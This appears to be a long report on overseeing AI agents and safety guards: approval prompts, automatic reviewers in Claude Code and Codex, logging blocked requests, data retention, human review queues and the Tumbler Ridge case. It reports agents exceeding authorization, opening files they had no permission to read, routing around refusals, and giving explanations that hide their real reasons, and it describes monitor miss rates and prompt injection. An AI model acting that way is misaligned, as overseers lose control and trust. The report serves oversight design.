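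Seeing fewer approval prompts did not make people noticeably more careful in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, a model approved routine actions and left ten for participants to decide, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

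A third group set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Overall, their blocking rate for overreaching actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that group's. The reason is unclear from Yan's data, but setting rules may have made participants feel protected already.

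### Letting a model approve instead

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with automatic decisions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. A language model checks other actions, such as running commands, in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, erring toward blocking, and then reasons about the actions it flagged. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. A separate guard scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

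In Anthropic's tests in March 2026, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full cascade blocked 0.4%. The cascade missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of changes does not authorize overwriting their history.

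When the pipeline blocks a tool call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer, so recovering from a false block usually takes one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the pipeline prompts the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It stopped 800 that people had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. In a test of prompt injection, no attack succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without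 it, so the test could hardly show a benefit.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's settings can't turn off permission checks, and if they are set to do so, the session starts with manual approval. If they are set to auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting and uses the built-in starting mode instead of the user's own default.

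OpenAI took a similar approach with Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent stays in the same sandbox, but a second agent replaces the person who approves requests to go outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and manual approval would have required a prompt for each of the other 720. The second agent approved 713 of those and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

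On artificial test cases, the second agent caught 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of the most serious prompt injections. Testers still found ways to mislead it, and it never checks what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn against treating it as a guarantee, especially against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### When to ask a person

For routine commands, the case for automatic decisions is strong. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous. At the rates Anthropic measured, auto mode would stop about nine of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions. A person as attentive as the paid testers would have to answer 10,000 prompts and would stop only one or two of the dangerous actions. This calculation combines results from different tests, but the gap is large enough that even considerable error would not close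 it.

The comparison changes if the person is careful and knows the system involved. Anthropic acknowledged in March that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode was arguably a step backward, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The user also has information that the model lacks, so if the model flags an action as dangerous but can't determine whether the user agreed to it, the obvious solution is to ask the user.

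An approval prompt needs to describe the consequences of an action, because a person who sees only the command has little basis for a decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether the action can be undone. It also warns that agents look for another route after a refusal, so rejecting one command may not stop the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable alone and still complete something the user has forbidden. It recommends that a prompt restate the user's request, identify the exact action, and explain what that action and earlier ones would do together. For the shop's support agent, a better prompt than "Run refund tool?" would be "Refund $400 for order 123? The customer asked only to change the delivery address, and you cannot reverse the payment."

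## 2024 to 2026: what is logged about a blocked request, and for how long

A user may complain about a block weeks later, when the company has retrained the guard and nobody remembers the case. Establishing what happened then depends on what the pipeline recorded and how much of that record the company has kept.

### One log entry

Suppose the online shop also sells workplace safety equipment. A customer asks the support agent, "Which detection tube would have shown the chlorine that poisoned two men in our tank?" The input guard misclassifies this as a question about poisoning people and blocks it. A complete log entry might look like this (all values are invented).

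| Field | Entry | What an auditor can establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Whether the block coincided with an outage, a new release or a wave of attacks |
| Account and session | Two random identifiers | Whether the guard kept blocking the same user |
| Agent | Support agent, version 14 | Which instructions and tools the agent had |
| Point of check | User's message, before the agent starts | Whether the agent could already have done something |
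| Decision | Block, enforced | Whether the user really got no answer, or the guard was in shadow mode |
| Guard status | Finished normally in 40 milliseconds | Whether the policy caused the block, or the guard crashed and failed closed |
| Score and threshold | 0.83 and 0.80 | How close the case was |
| Category and rule | Chemical harm, rule 4.2 | Which rule the guard applied |
| Guard version | 3.1 | Which model to run again |
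| Policy version | 3 November 2026 | Which rules and thresholds were in force |
| Content | Encrypted copy for 30 days, keyed hash for longer | What the customer wrote |
| Message shown | Standard reply 7 | What the customer saw |
| Review outcome | False block, 13 November | Whether a person agreed with the guard |

The review happens a day after the block. The pipeline should add its outcome to the log as a new entry that points to the original, so that nobody needs permission to edit old entries.

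A hash is a short code that a mathematical function computes from a text. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and the function can't be run backward to recover the text. A company can therefore delete a blocked message in December and keep only its hash in the log. If the customer complains in January and pastes in the message, the company can hash it and check that it matches the log entry. With an ordinary hash, however, someone could uncover a short text such as a card number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. A keyed hash prevents this by adding a secret key to the calculation, as long as the key stays secret.

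An agent that reads outside material needs a fuller record. Zhang and colleagues propose logging the source of every document the agent retrieves, its rank in the search results and a hash of the passage the agent read. A changed hash shows that someone has edited the page, which may help explain why the agent began to misbehave at the same time. They also recommend comparing the raw text with a cleaned-up version, since attackers can hide characters that people don't see. A log that kept only the cleaned-up version would lose this evidence. Their position paper does not test how many attacks such records would reveal.

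### Why the entry needs version numbers

Suppose an auditor reruns the customer's message in December and gets a score of 0.41. Without version numbers, the auditor can't tell whether the guard malfunctioned in November or the company has retrained it since. Retraining can change many decisions. For example, after Sangfor retrained its guard on role-play requests, the new version would allow nearly all the role-play requests that the old one had wrongly blocked.

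To reproduce a decision, the auditor needs the same guard, policy and threshold, and the same input, including any earlier conversation the guard received. If the guard is a language model, the auditor also needs its exact prompt and settings. Even with these, the model may return different results for the same text, so the auditor should run it several times and count how often it blocks. A company that rents its guard from a vendor can reproduce a decision only if the vendor keeps old versions available.

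### Four kinds of explanation

- A category code, such as "chemical harm", is easy to count and to translate into other languages. It is also vague. The customer with the detection tube would learn that the problem concerned chemicals, but not what to change.
- A cited rule is more specific. If rule 4.2 forbids help with poisoning people, a reviewer can see at once that it doesn't fit a question about safety equipment.
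- A highlighted passage works well when a guard looks for something definite, such as a card number. It can mislead when the guard reads the whole exchange. A probe that averages its scores over many tokens may pass the threshold several words after the text that raised the average.
- A reason written by a language model is the easiest to read and can cover the context. It is also the hardest to check.

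More detail about why a request was blocked helps honest customers reword their questions but also shows attackers what to disguise. A company can therefore show the user the category and a way to appeal, and keep the score, rule and passage for reviewers. An internal coding agent, however, can use the full reason to find a safer way to do the job, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

### Whether a written reason is the real one

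A language model can write a plausible reason that has little to do with how it reached its decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), models answered multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to choose (A) when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in models that reason at length before answering. When a hint added to the question changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

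Both studies used exam-style questions and older models, so their percentages may not apply to a guard that compares a message with a written policy. The studies are still good reason not to accept a guard's explanation as proof of what caused a block. Some guards produce no explanation, such as Anthropic's 2026 design, which adds a probe's score to a classifier's. Any explanation the user reads then has to come from somewhere else, such as a template for the category.

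An auditor can find the cause more reliably by replaying the request with parts changed and seeing which changes alter the decision. Suppose the guard in the example output the reason "The message names a toxic gas." The auditor loads guard version 3.1 and tries four versions of the message.

| Version of the message | Score | Decision at a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.83 | Block |
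| "gas" in place of "chlorine" | 0.81 | Block |
| "product" in place of "detection tube" | 0.88 | Block |
| Without "that poisoned two men" | 0.34 | Allow |

In this invented case, the written reason is wrong. The mention of victims caused the block, and the name of the gas hardly mattered. One remedy the replay suggests is adding harmless questions about workplace accidents to the guard's training data.

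Replays have their own problems. If either of two passages would be enough for a block, removing only one doesn't lift it, and the auditor may conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since a message with 10 parts has 1,024 of them. Cutting words may also change the guard's score just by making a sentence odd. Above all, a replay needs the original text. Once the company has deleted its copy and kept only the hash, it can confirm what the customer wrote but can't investigate why the guard blocked it.

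### What Anthropic's API returns after a block

In 2025, when Anthropic blocked a request sent through Claude's API, the interface for other software, it returned the word "refusal" as the reason the response had stopped. It included no message, so developers had to write their own. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents the current format, which adds a category and a one-sentence explanation.

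| Field | Value in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | A code for this response | Identifies the case |
| `model` | `claude-fable-5` | Shows which model declined |
| `content` | Empty | The user gets no text |
| `stop_reason` | `refusal` | Separates a block from a finished answer |
| `category` | `cyber` | Names the policy area |
| `explanation` | "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." | Text to show to a person |
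| `usage` | 412 input tokens, 0 output tokens | Shows that the block came before any output |

The explanation only restates the category. Anthropic warns that the wording may change, so software should display it and not interpret it. In a separate guide for Fable 5, the sample explanation for the same category mentions Anthropic's Usage Policy instead.

There are five categories, and Anthropic notes for most of them that harmless work can trigger a block.

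| Category | What it covers | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Harm through malware or software vulnerabilities | No |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Requests to print the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

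Anthropic charges for some blocks to make large-scale attacks on its safeguards more expensive, but only in categories where it measures few false blocks, so the free categories are probably those where it expects more mistakes. A block can also arrive with no category, which developers should treat as normal. The list of categories changes, and Anthropic names only three in the Fable 5 guide, so a company that compares blocks over several months should record which version of the list applied.

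A refusal is easy to overlook because it arrives with status code 200, which web software uses for success. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based on error rates won't detect it. A refused request in a batch job also counts as "succeeded". Two other kinds of refusal look different. A request that fails validation produces an error code, and a refusal that the model itself writes arrives as ordinary text, so a developer who counts only the `refusal` label will miss it.

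The developer can have another model answer the blocked request. The response then names the model that answered and records which one declined and why. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model. Responses to those requests contain no record of a handoff, because no model declined, so a developer can count them only in the usage data. To remember the route, Anthropic stores a hash of the conversation and the model's name, but not the text.

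The response has no field for the classifier's score, threshold or version. A developer can therefore log the block and its category, but can't reproduce the decision or tell how close the score was to the threshold. This may be deliberate, since live scores like those the government testers had would help an attacker.

When a request to a Fable model is blocked in the Claude apps, Anthropic gives users more options than explanation. They can edit the message and try again, or send it unchanged to a less capable model.

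### Making changes to the log visible

A log is weak evidence if someone can alter it unnoticed. An employee might want to hide a mistake, and an intruder usually wants to remove traces. A common protection is to chain the entries together with hashes:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function. Each entry's hash depends on the previous hash, and therefore on everything earlier in the log. Real hashes are often 64 characters long, but this example uses four.

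| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request 501, allow | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Request 502, block | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | Request 503, allow | b904 | 2fd8 |

If someone changes "block" to "allow" in entry 2, its hash might become 51aa, but entry 3 still contains b904, so the mismatch exposes the change. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate entry 3 and everything after it. To make this detectable, the company regularly sends the latest hash to a place the log's administrators can't change, such as an outside auditor. The recalculated log would no longer end in 2fd8, the hash saved there. The outside copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, which the chain alone would not show.

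Checking a long hash chain requires recalculating every hash in it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, arranges the hashes in a tree instead, so an auditor needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries.

Deleting a message stored in a hash-chained log would break the chain. A company can avoid this by putting only the message's keyed hash in the chained entry and storing the encrypted message elsewhere, which it can then delete after 30 days. The remaining entry may still count as personal data if the company can link it to a customer.

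None of this guarantees that an entry was true when the pipeline wrote it. An agent that reports its own actions can leave some out, and one that can run system commands may be able to delete files, including its own log, by mistake or because of a planted instruction. The logger must therefore be outside the agent's control. It should run as a separate program with its own credentials, and the agent should not have permission to change or delete entries.

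Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an agent benchmark on this principle. For 210 tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare, their system recorded every tool call, data access and message between agents, and saved the state of the environment before and after. It used none of the agents' own accounts as evidence. The researchers found that agents could give a correct and harmless final answer after opening files they had no permission to read, and that violations accumulated as tasks got longer. This is good evidence that logging only final answers is not enough. The study didn't test whether agents tamper with logs when they can.

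### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (2024) requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help decide who gets public benefits, and some that serve as safety components in regulated products. A shop's AI support agent would not normally qualify. Three of the Act's articles deal with logs.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
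|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the design of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name | Keep the automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use a system in their work | Keep the automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months |

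A software company that sells a tool for screening applicants is the provider, and an employer that uses the tool is the deployer. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change this period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records they already have to keep under financial regulation.

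Article 12 requires logs that help to identify situations in which the system may pose a risk and that support monitoring after its release. A guard's decisions would often qualify, but the article doesn't specifically require scores, thresholds, policy versions or hash chains. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

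The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to those in regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Their agreement doesn't change the law by itself, so a company relying on the later dates should check them against the amended text in the EU's Official Journal.

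A company could keep its log entries for six months and delete the messages themselves after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep the input for its kind of system as well. For the service with a million requests a day, entries of one kilobyte each, without the messages, would take up about 180 gigabytes over six months, which is cheap to store.

### The case for keeping conversations

A guard that checks one exchange at a time can't detect misuse spread over many. For this reason, on June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and responses be stored for 30 days on its most capable models. These are the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models from version 5 onward, which the company calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes two kinds of such misuse: an attacker sending hundreds of slight variations of one request until one works,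 and larger campaigns, such as espionage or extortion, that become visible only across many requests. Another reason for the rule is that a thief with a stolen password may send requests from a company's account that look normal individually but differ from the company's usual activity.

These examples don't all require the same data. At the error rates of the guard in the million-requests-a-day example, an attacker who tried 60 variations would get about 57 blocks, while an ordinary user who sent 60 requests would get 0.06 on average. A log of decisions without any text would be enough to expose that attacker. It would also flag a toxicologist whose honest questions the guard keeps blocking, so someone would still have to find out what the requests were about. The case for storing text is much stronger for a campaign made of harmless-looking steps, because it leaves no blocks to count.

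Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in certain cases, such as when an automatic system has flagged the content. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

### The case for zero retention

Under zero data retention, the provider discards the prompt and response after processing a request, so they can't later leak or be read by an employee. Before the new rule, businesses with such an agreement could use every Claude model without Anthropic storing their prompts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models because storage conflicted with privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR can permit 30 days of storage, but it requires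 companies to have a legal basis for keeping personal data and to limit how long they keep it. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies also have to notify their own customers and update contracts for each new vendor that holds such data.

Some records have always remained under zero-retention agreements. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements to enforce its rules. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives the retention periods for most other records.

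| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Hash used to route a conversation after a block | About 1 hour |
| Batch jobs | 29 days |
| Prompts and responses on Covered Models | 30 days |
| Conversations that its safety systems have flagged | Up to 2 years |
| Activity feed for customers' compliance teams | 6 years |

The two-year exception applies even to customers with a zero-retention agreement, so a false block could cause Anthropic to keep a conversation it would otherwise have discarded immediately.

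OpenAI responded to the same conflict in August 2026. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, an automatic check for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's systems or, in an option still under development, on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the check finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, and can decide whether to act against the account. It doesn't see the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, since the law requires OpenAI to report them. OpenAI was then testing the system with early customers and planned to begin the rollout in September.

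### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own compromise on September 1, 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) still stores conversations so that software can search them for patterns, but the storage belongs to the customer. It works as follows:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and record of who opened what.
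2. Prompts and responses go into that storage. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems search a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords.
4. If they find something, they create a report called a Safety Case, and the customer's own staff decide what to do.

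A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). A company can feed it into its existing security software without spreading confidential text, but a reviewer who needs to read the prompts or responses has to find them in the company's own records.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says EFS is as private as zero retention. That is fair with respect to Anthropic's own staff, who can't read the conversations. Under EFS, however, a copy exists, which the customer has to protect from intruders and may have to produce in a lawsuit. If the customer uses Claude in a high-risk system, the logs in its own storage are probably also "under its control" as the EU AI Act uses the phrase, so it would have to keep them for the required six months.

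Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays the cloud provider for storage and for moving the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must also staff the alert queue. Reviewing its own alerts may be an advantage for a large bank, whose reviewers already have clearance to read confidential files and know what its employees normally do, but a small firm may have nobody to read the alerts at night.

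EFS also depends on the customer's honesty. It suits a company with a stolen password or an agent that has gone beyond its task. An alert achieves little if the people who receive it are the ones misusing the model, although the guards that check each exchange still apply. An attacker who splits a campaign across several companies' accounts might also escape notice if the software searches each company's data separately.

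### How far the rollout has got

In September, Anthropic aimed to make EFS broadly available during the fall and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until then. EFS entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. According to Pogorelec, it works on Anthropic's own platform, including the version on Amazon's cloud, and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. Customers could store the data with Amazon or Google, but not yet on Azure, as Anthropic had promised in September. Where Amazon or Google runs the Claude service itself, that company also operates the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment.

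EFS doesn't cover every feature. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and hosted agent sessions from customers who use EFS on the Claude API. Other features, such as file storage and code execution, may still work but fall outside the agreement, so Anthropic keeps their data under its usual rules. A developer who uploads a confidential file this way may get no warning that it has left their company's own storage.

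It is also unclear whether Anthropic keeps flagged conversations under EFS. Its documentation lists the two-year exception under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", and EFS is one of the arrangements on the same page. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's promise to keep no copy once the data has reached the customer's storage. A company that chose EFS for its privacy should have the contract specify whether the exception or the promise applies.

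## 2025 and 2026: how people review flagged conversations

A day after the shop's guard blocked the question about the detection tube, a reviewer found it in the review queue, a list of decisions for a person to check, read it and marked the block as a mistake. OpenAI's review queue drew public attention in February 2026, when news organizations reported that OpenAI's staff had examined the account of someone who later committed a mass shooting and had decided not to tell the police.

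### How a case moves through the queue

Most cases in a review queue are blocked requests. The queue also includes users' appeals and accounts whose requests look suspicious only when read together. The pipeline should add some allowed requests as well, because reviewers who see only blocked requests can't find the harmful ones that the system allowed.

Software then ranks the cases. A simple rule is

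priority = chance that the case is harmful × severity of the harm

The values in this table are invented.

| Case | Chance | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible threat to kill someone | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Request for malware | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| Appeal about the detection tube | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Insult | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |

Ranking alerts only by how likely they are to be real would put the insult first. Including severity moves the possible death threat to the top, even though 19 out of 20 such alerts are false alarms. The company has to estimate the likelihood from earlier reviews, because a guard's score is not a probability. In the example of a million requests a day, every blocked request scored above the threshold, but only 9% were harmful.

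The rule can delay appeals indefinitely. The customer with the detection tube is almost certainly harmless, so reviewers could keep putting serious cases ahead of the appeal. A company can prevent this by setting a deadline for appeals or assigning them to separate reviewers.

The reviewer needs the request, any reply, the earlier conversation and the text of the rule. The user's name and payment details can usually stay hidden. The reviewer then chooses an outcome, which also serves as a label for the guard.

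| Outcome | When it fits | Label for the request |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold the block | The request broke the rule | Harmful |
| Reverse the block | The guard misread the request | Harmless |
| Warn the user | A minor or first violation | Harmful |
| Suspend the account | Serious or repeated violations | A separate label for each request |
| Report to the authorities | Someone may be in danger | A separate label for each request |

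The labels go into the guard's next training set and help the company choose thresholds, so they have to describe the request, not the punishment. If the shop suspended a customer and labeled all of that customer's messages harmful, the guard might learn to block questions about opening hours. A reviewer who thinks a rule is too strict should still label the request by the rule and raise the problem with the rule's authors. Otherwise the guard learns a mixture of the written rules and the reviewers' opinions.

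### What nine reviewers can cover

The example service blocks 1,095 requests a day. Reviewing them all at four minutes each takes 73 hours, or about nine people working eight-hour days. Covering all seven days of the week takes 13 people working 40 hours each, not counting holidays and sick leave. The lower threshold in the earlier table, which stops four more harmful requests, would require about 84 reviewers a day instead of nine.

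A company that can't afford nine reviewers has to choose which blocks to read.

| Plan | Hours a day | What it can measure | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,095 blocks | 73 | Precision, the false-block rate and which topics cause mistakes | Misses |
| 100 random blocks | 6.7 | Precision and the false-block rate, approximately | Misses, and rare kinds of case |
| The 100 most severe | 6.7 | How many of the gravest alerts are real | Misses, and precision overall |

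A random sample of 100 puts the guard's precision between about 3% and 14%. A month of daily samples narrows the range to about 8% to 10%. That is enough to notice that a new guard version is making more mistakes, but each day's sample would include a particular dangerous request only 9% of the time. About 900 wrongly blocked users a day would also go without a correction unless they appealed.

Reading the most severe cases is the better way to find dangerous users, but reviewers learn little from it about the guard's overall precision. If 40 of the 100 most severe alerts are real, precision for the other 995 could still be close to zero. A company with two reviewers could therefore have one read the most severe cases and the other read a random sample.

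### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about review

In August 2025, OpenAI described how it handles conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others. According to the passage that Al-Sibai quoted at the news site Futurism, a small team reviews these conversations and can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* notes that, to respect users' privacy, OpenAI does not automatically refer those who may harm themselves.

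OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the review process in more detail. Classifiers, reasoning models and lists of forbidden content flag an account or conversation. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior, then dismisses the case, finds a violation or passes it on. The most worrying cases get a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk.

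When OpenAI bans a user, it may also disable their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI promises to review users' appeals but doesn't say whether a different reviewer handles them, which matters because people tend to stand by their own decisions. It also gives no figures for the number of cases, the time each takes or the share of appeals that succeed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

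OpenAI limits what its safety reviewers can access. However, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that other people also read users' prompts to improve the company's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information.

Anthropic's *Building Safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company warns users and, in severe cases, closes their accounts. Software summarizes individual conversations and looks for patterns across the summaries to find misuse that isn't visible in any single exchange.

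Anthropic also reports some users to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the AI commentator Brinsa (2026) counted two such reports within six weeks, one about a user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for making either report. OpenAI has published a standard, but its staff disagreed about how to apply it in the case that later became public.

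### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. The victims were the attacker's mother and half-brother, five students and a teacher. The attacker also died. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI's automated system flagged the posts. OpenAI described the violation as "furtherance of violent activities," as quoted in the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

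O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that human reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that about a dozen employees debated the case. Some saw a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it.

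OpenAI said it didn't tell the police about the account because it didn't meet the company's criterion of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI also told the newspaper that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause.

The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him.

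The attacker got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the attacker's name. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it did not detect this account.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter, dated 16 days after the attack, lists several changes. OpenAI had relaxed its criteria so that it could refer a user who had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. Under these criteria, it would have referred the account. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users, and regular checks of the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

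Some of this work had begun months before the attack, and the letter doesn't mention OpenAI reviewing again the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. A company that loosens a referral rule should apply the new rule to recent cases, just as it would test a new guard on old traffic. It can do this if its logs still contain the conversations.

Referrals have since risen sharply. OpenAI typically made 15 to 30 a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a yearly rate more than 26 times as high. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for this number, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that it gave no breakdown.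 The increase shows that OpenAI now refers cases much more readily, but outsiders can't judge whether it refers the right ones without knowing how often the police found a real danger. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could include this information.

IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI in 2026, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. The woman had also saved threatening messages, and the police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years of probation without a conviction. Because he had named a victim and a deadline,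 the case would probably have met even the old criteria.

Whether a referral would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack is much less certain. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI on the grounds that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented it. The police already knew the attacker; they had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A warning might have meant more to officers who knew this history than to OpenAI's reviewers, but the earlier visits had not prevented the attack.

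Outsiders also can't fully check the reviewers' judgment. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history. Under a policy in force since January, OpenAI gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). A journalist has published some of the conversations, and Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* that the chatbot had helped the attacker get around its safeguards.

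### How often reviewers disagree

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reports that mental health clinicians who graded the same replies to users in distress agreed 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians were judging whether a reply was acceptable, so ordinary reviewers with a detailed rulebook might agree more or less often.

Agreement rates can also look better than they are. In the example, 91% of blocks are mistakes. Two reviewers who labeled 91% of cases "legitimate" at random, without reading them, would agree about 84% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

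kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agreed on 90% of the blocks, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.84) ÷ (1 − 0.84), or about 0.4, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. *WildGuard* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2024) presents a guard model and a test set in which three people labeled each item. It reports kappa values of about 0.5 for whether a prompt or a reply was harmful.

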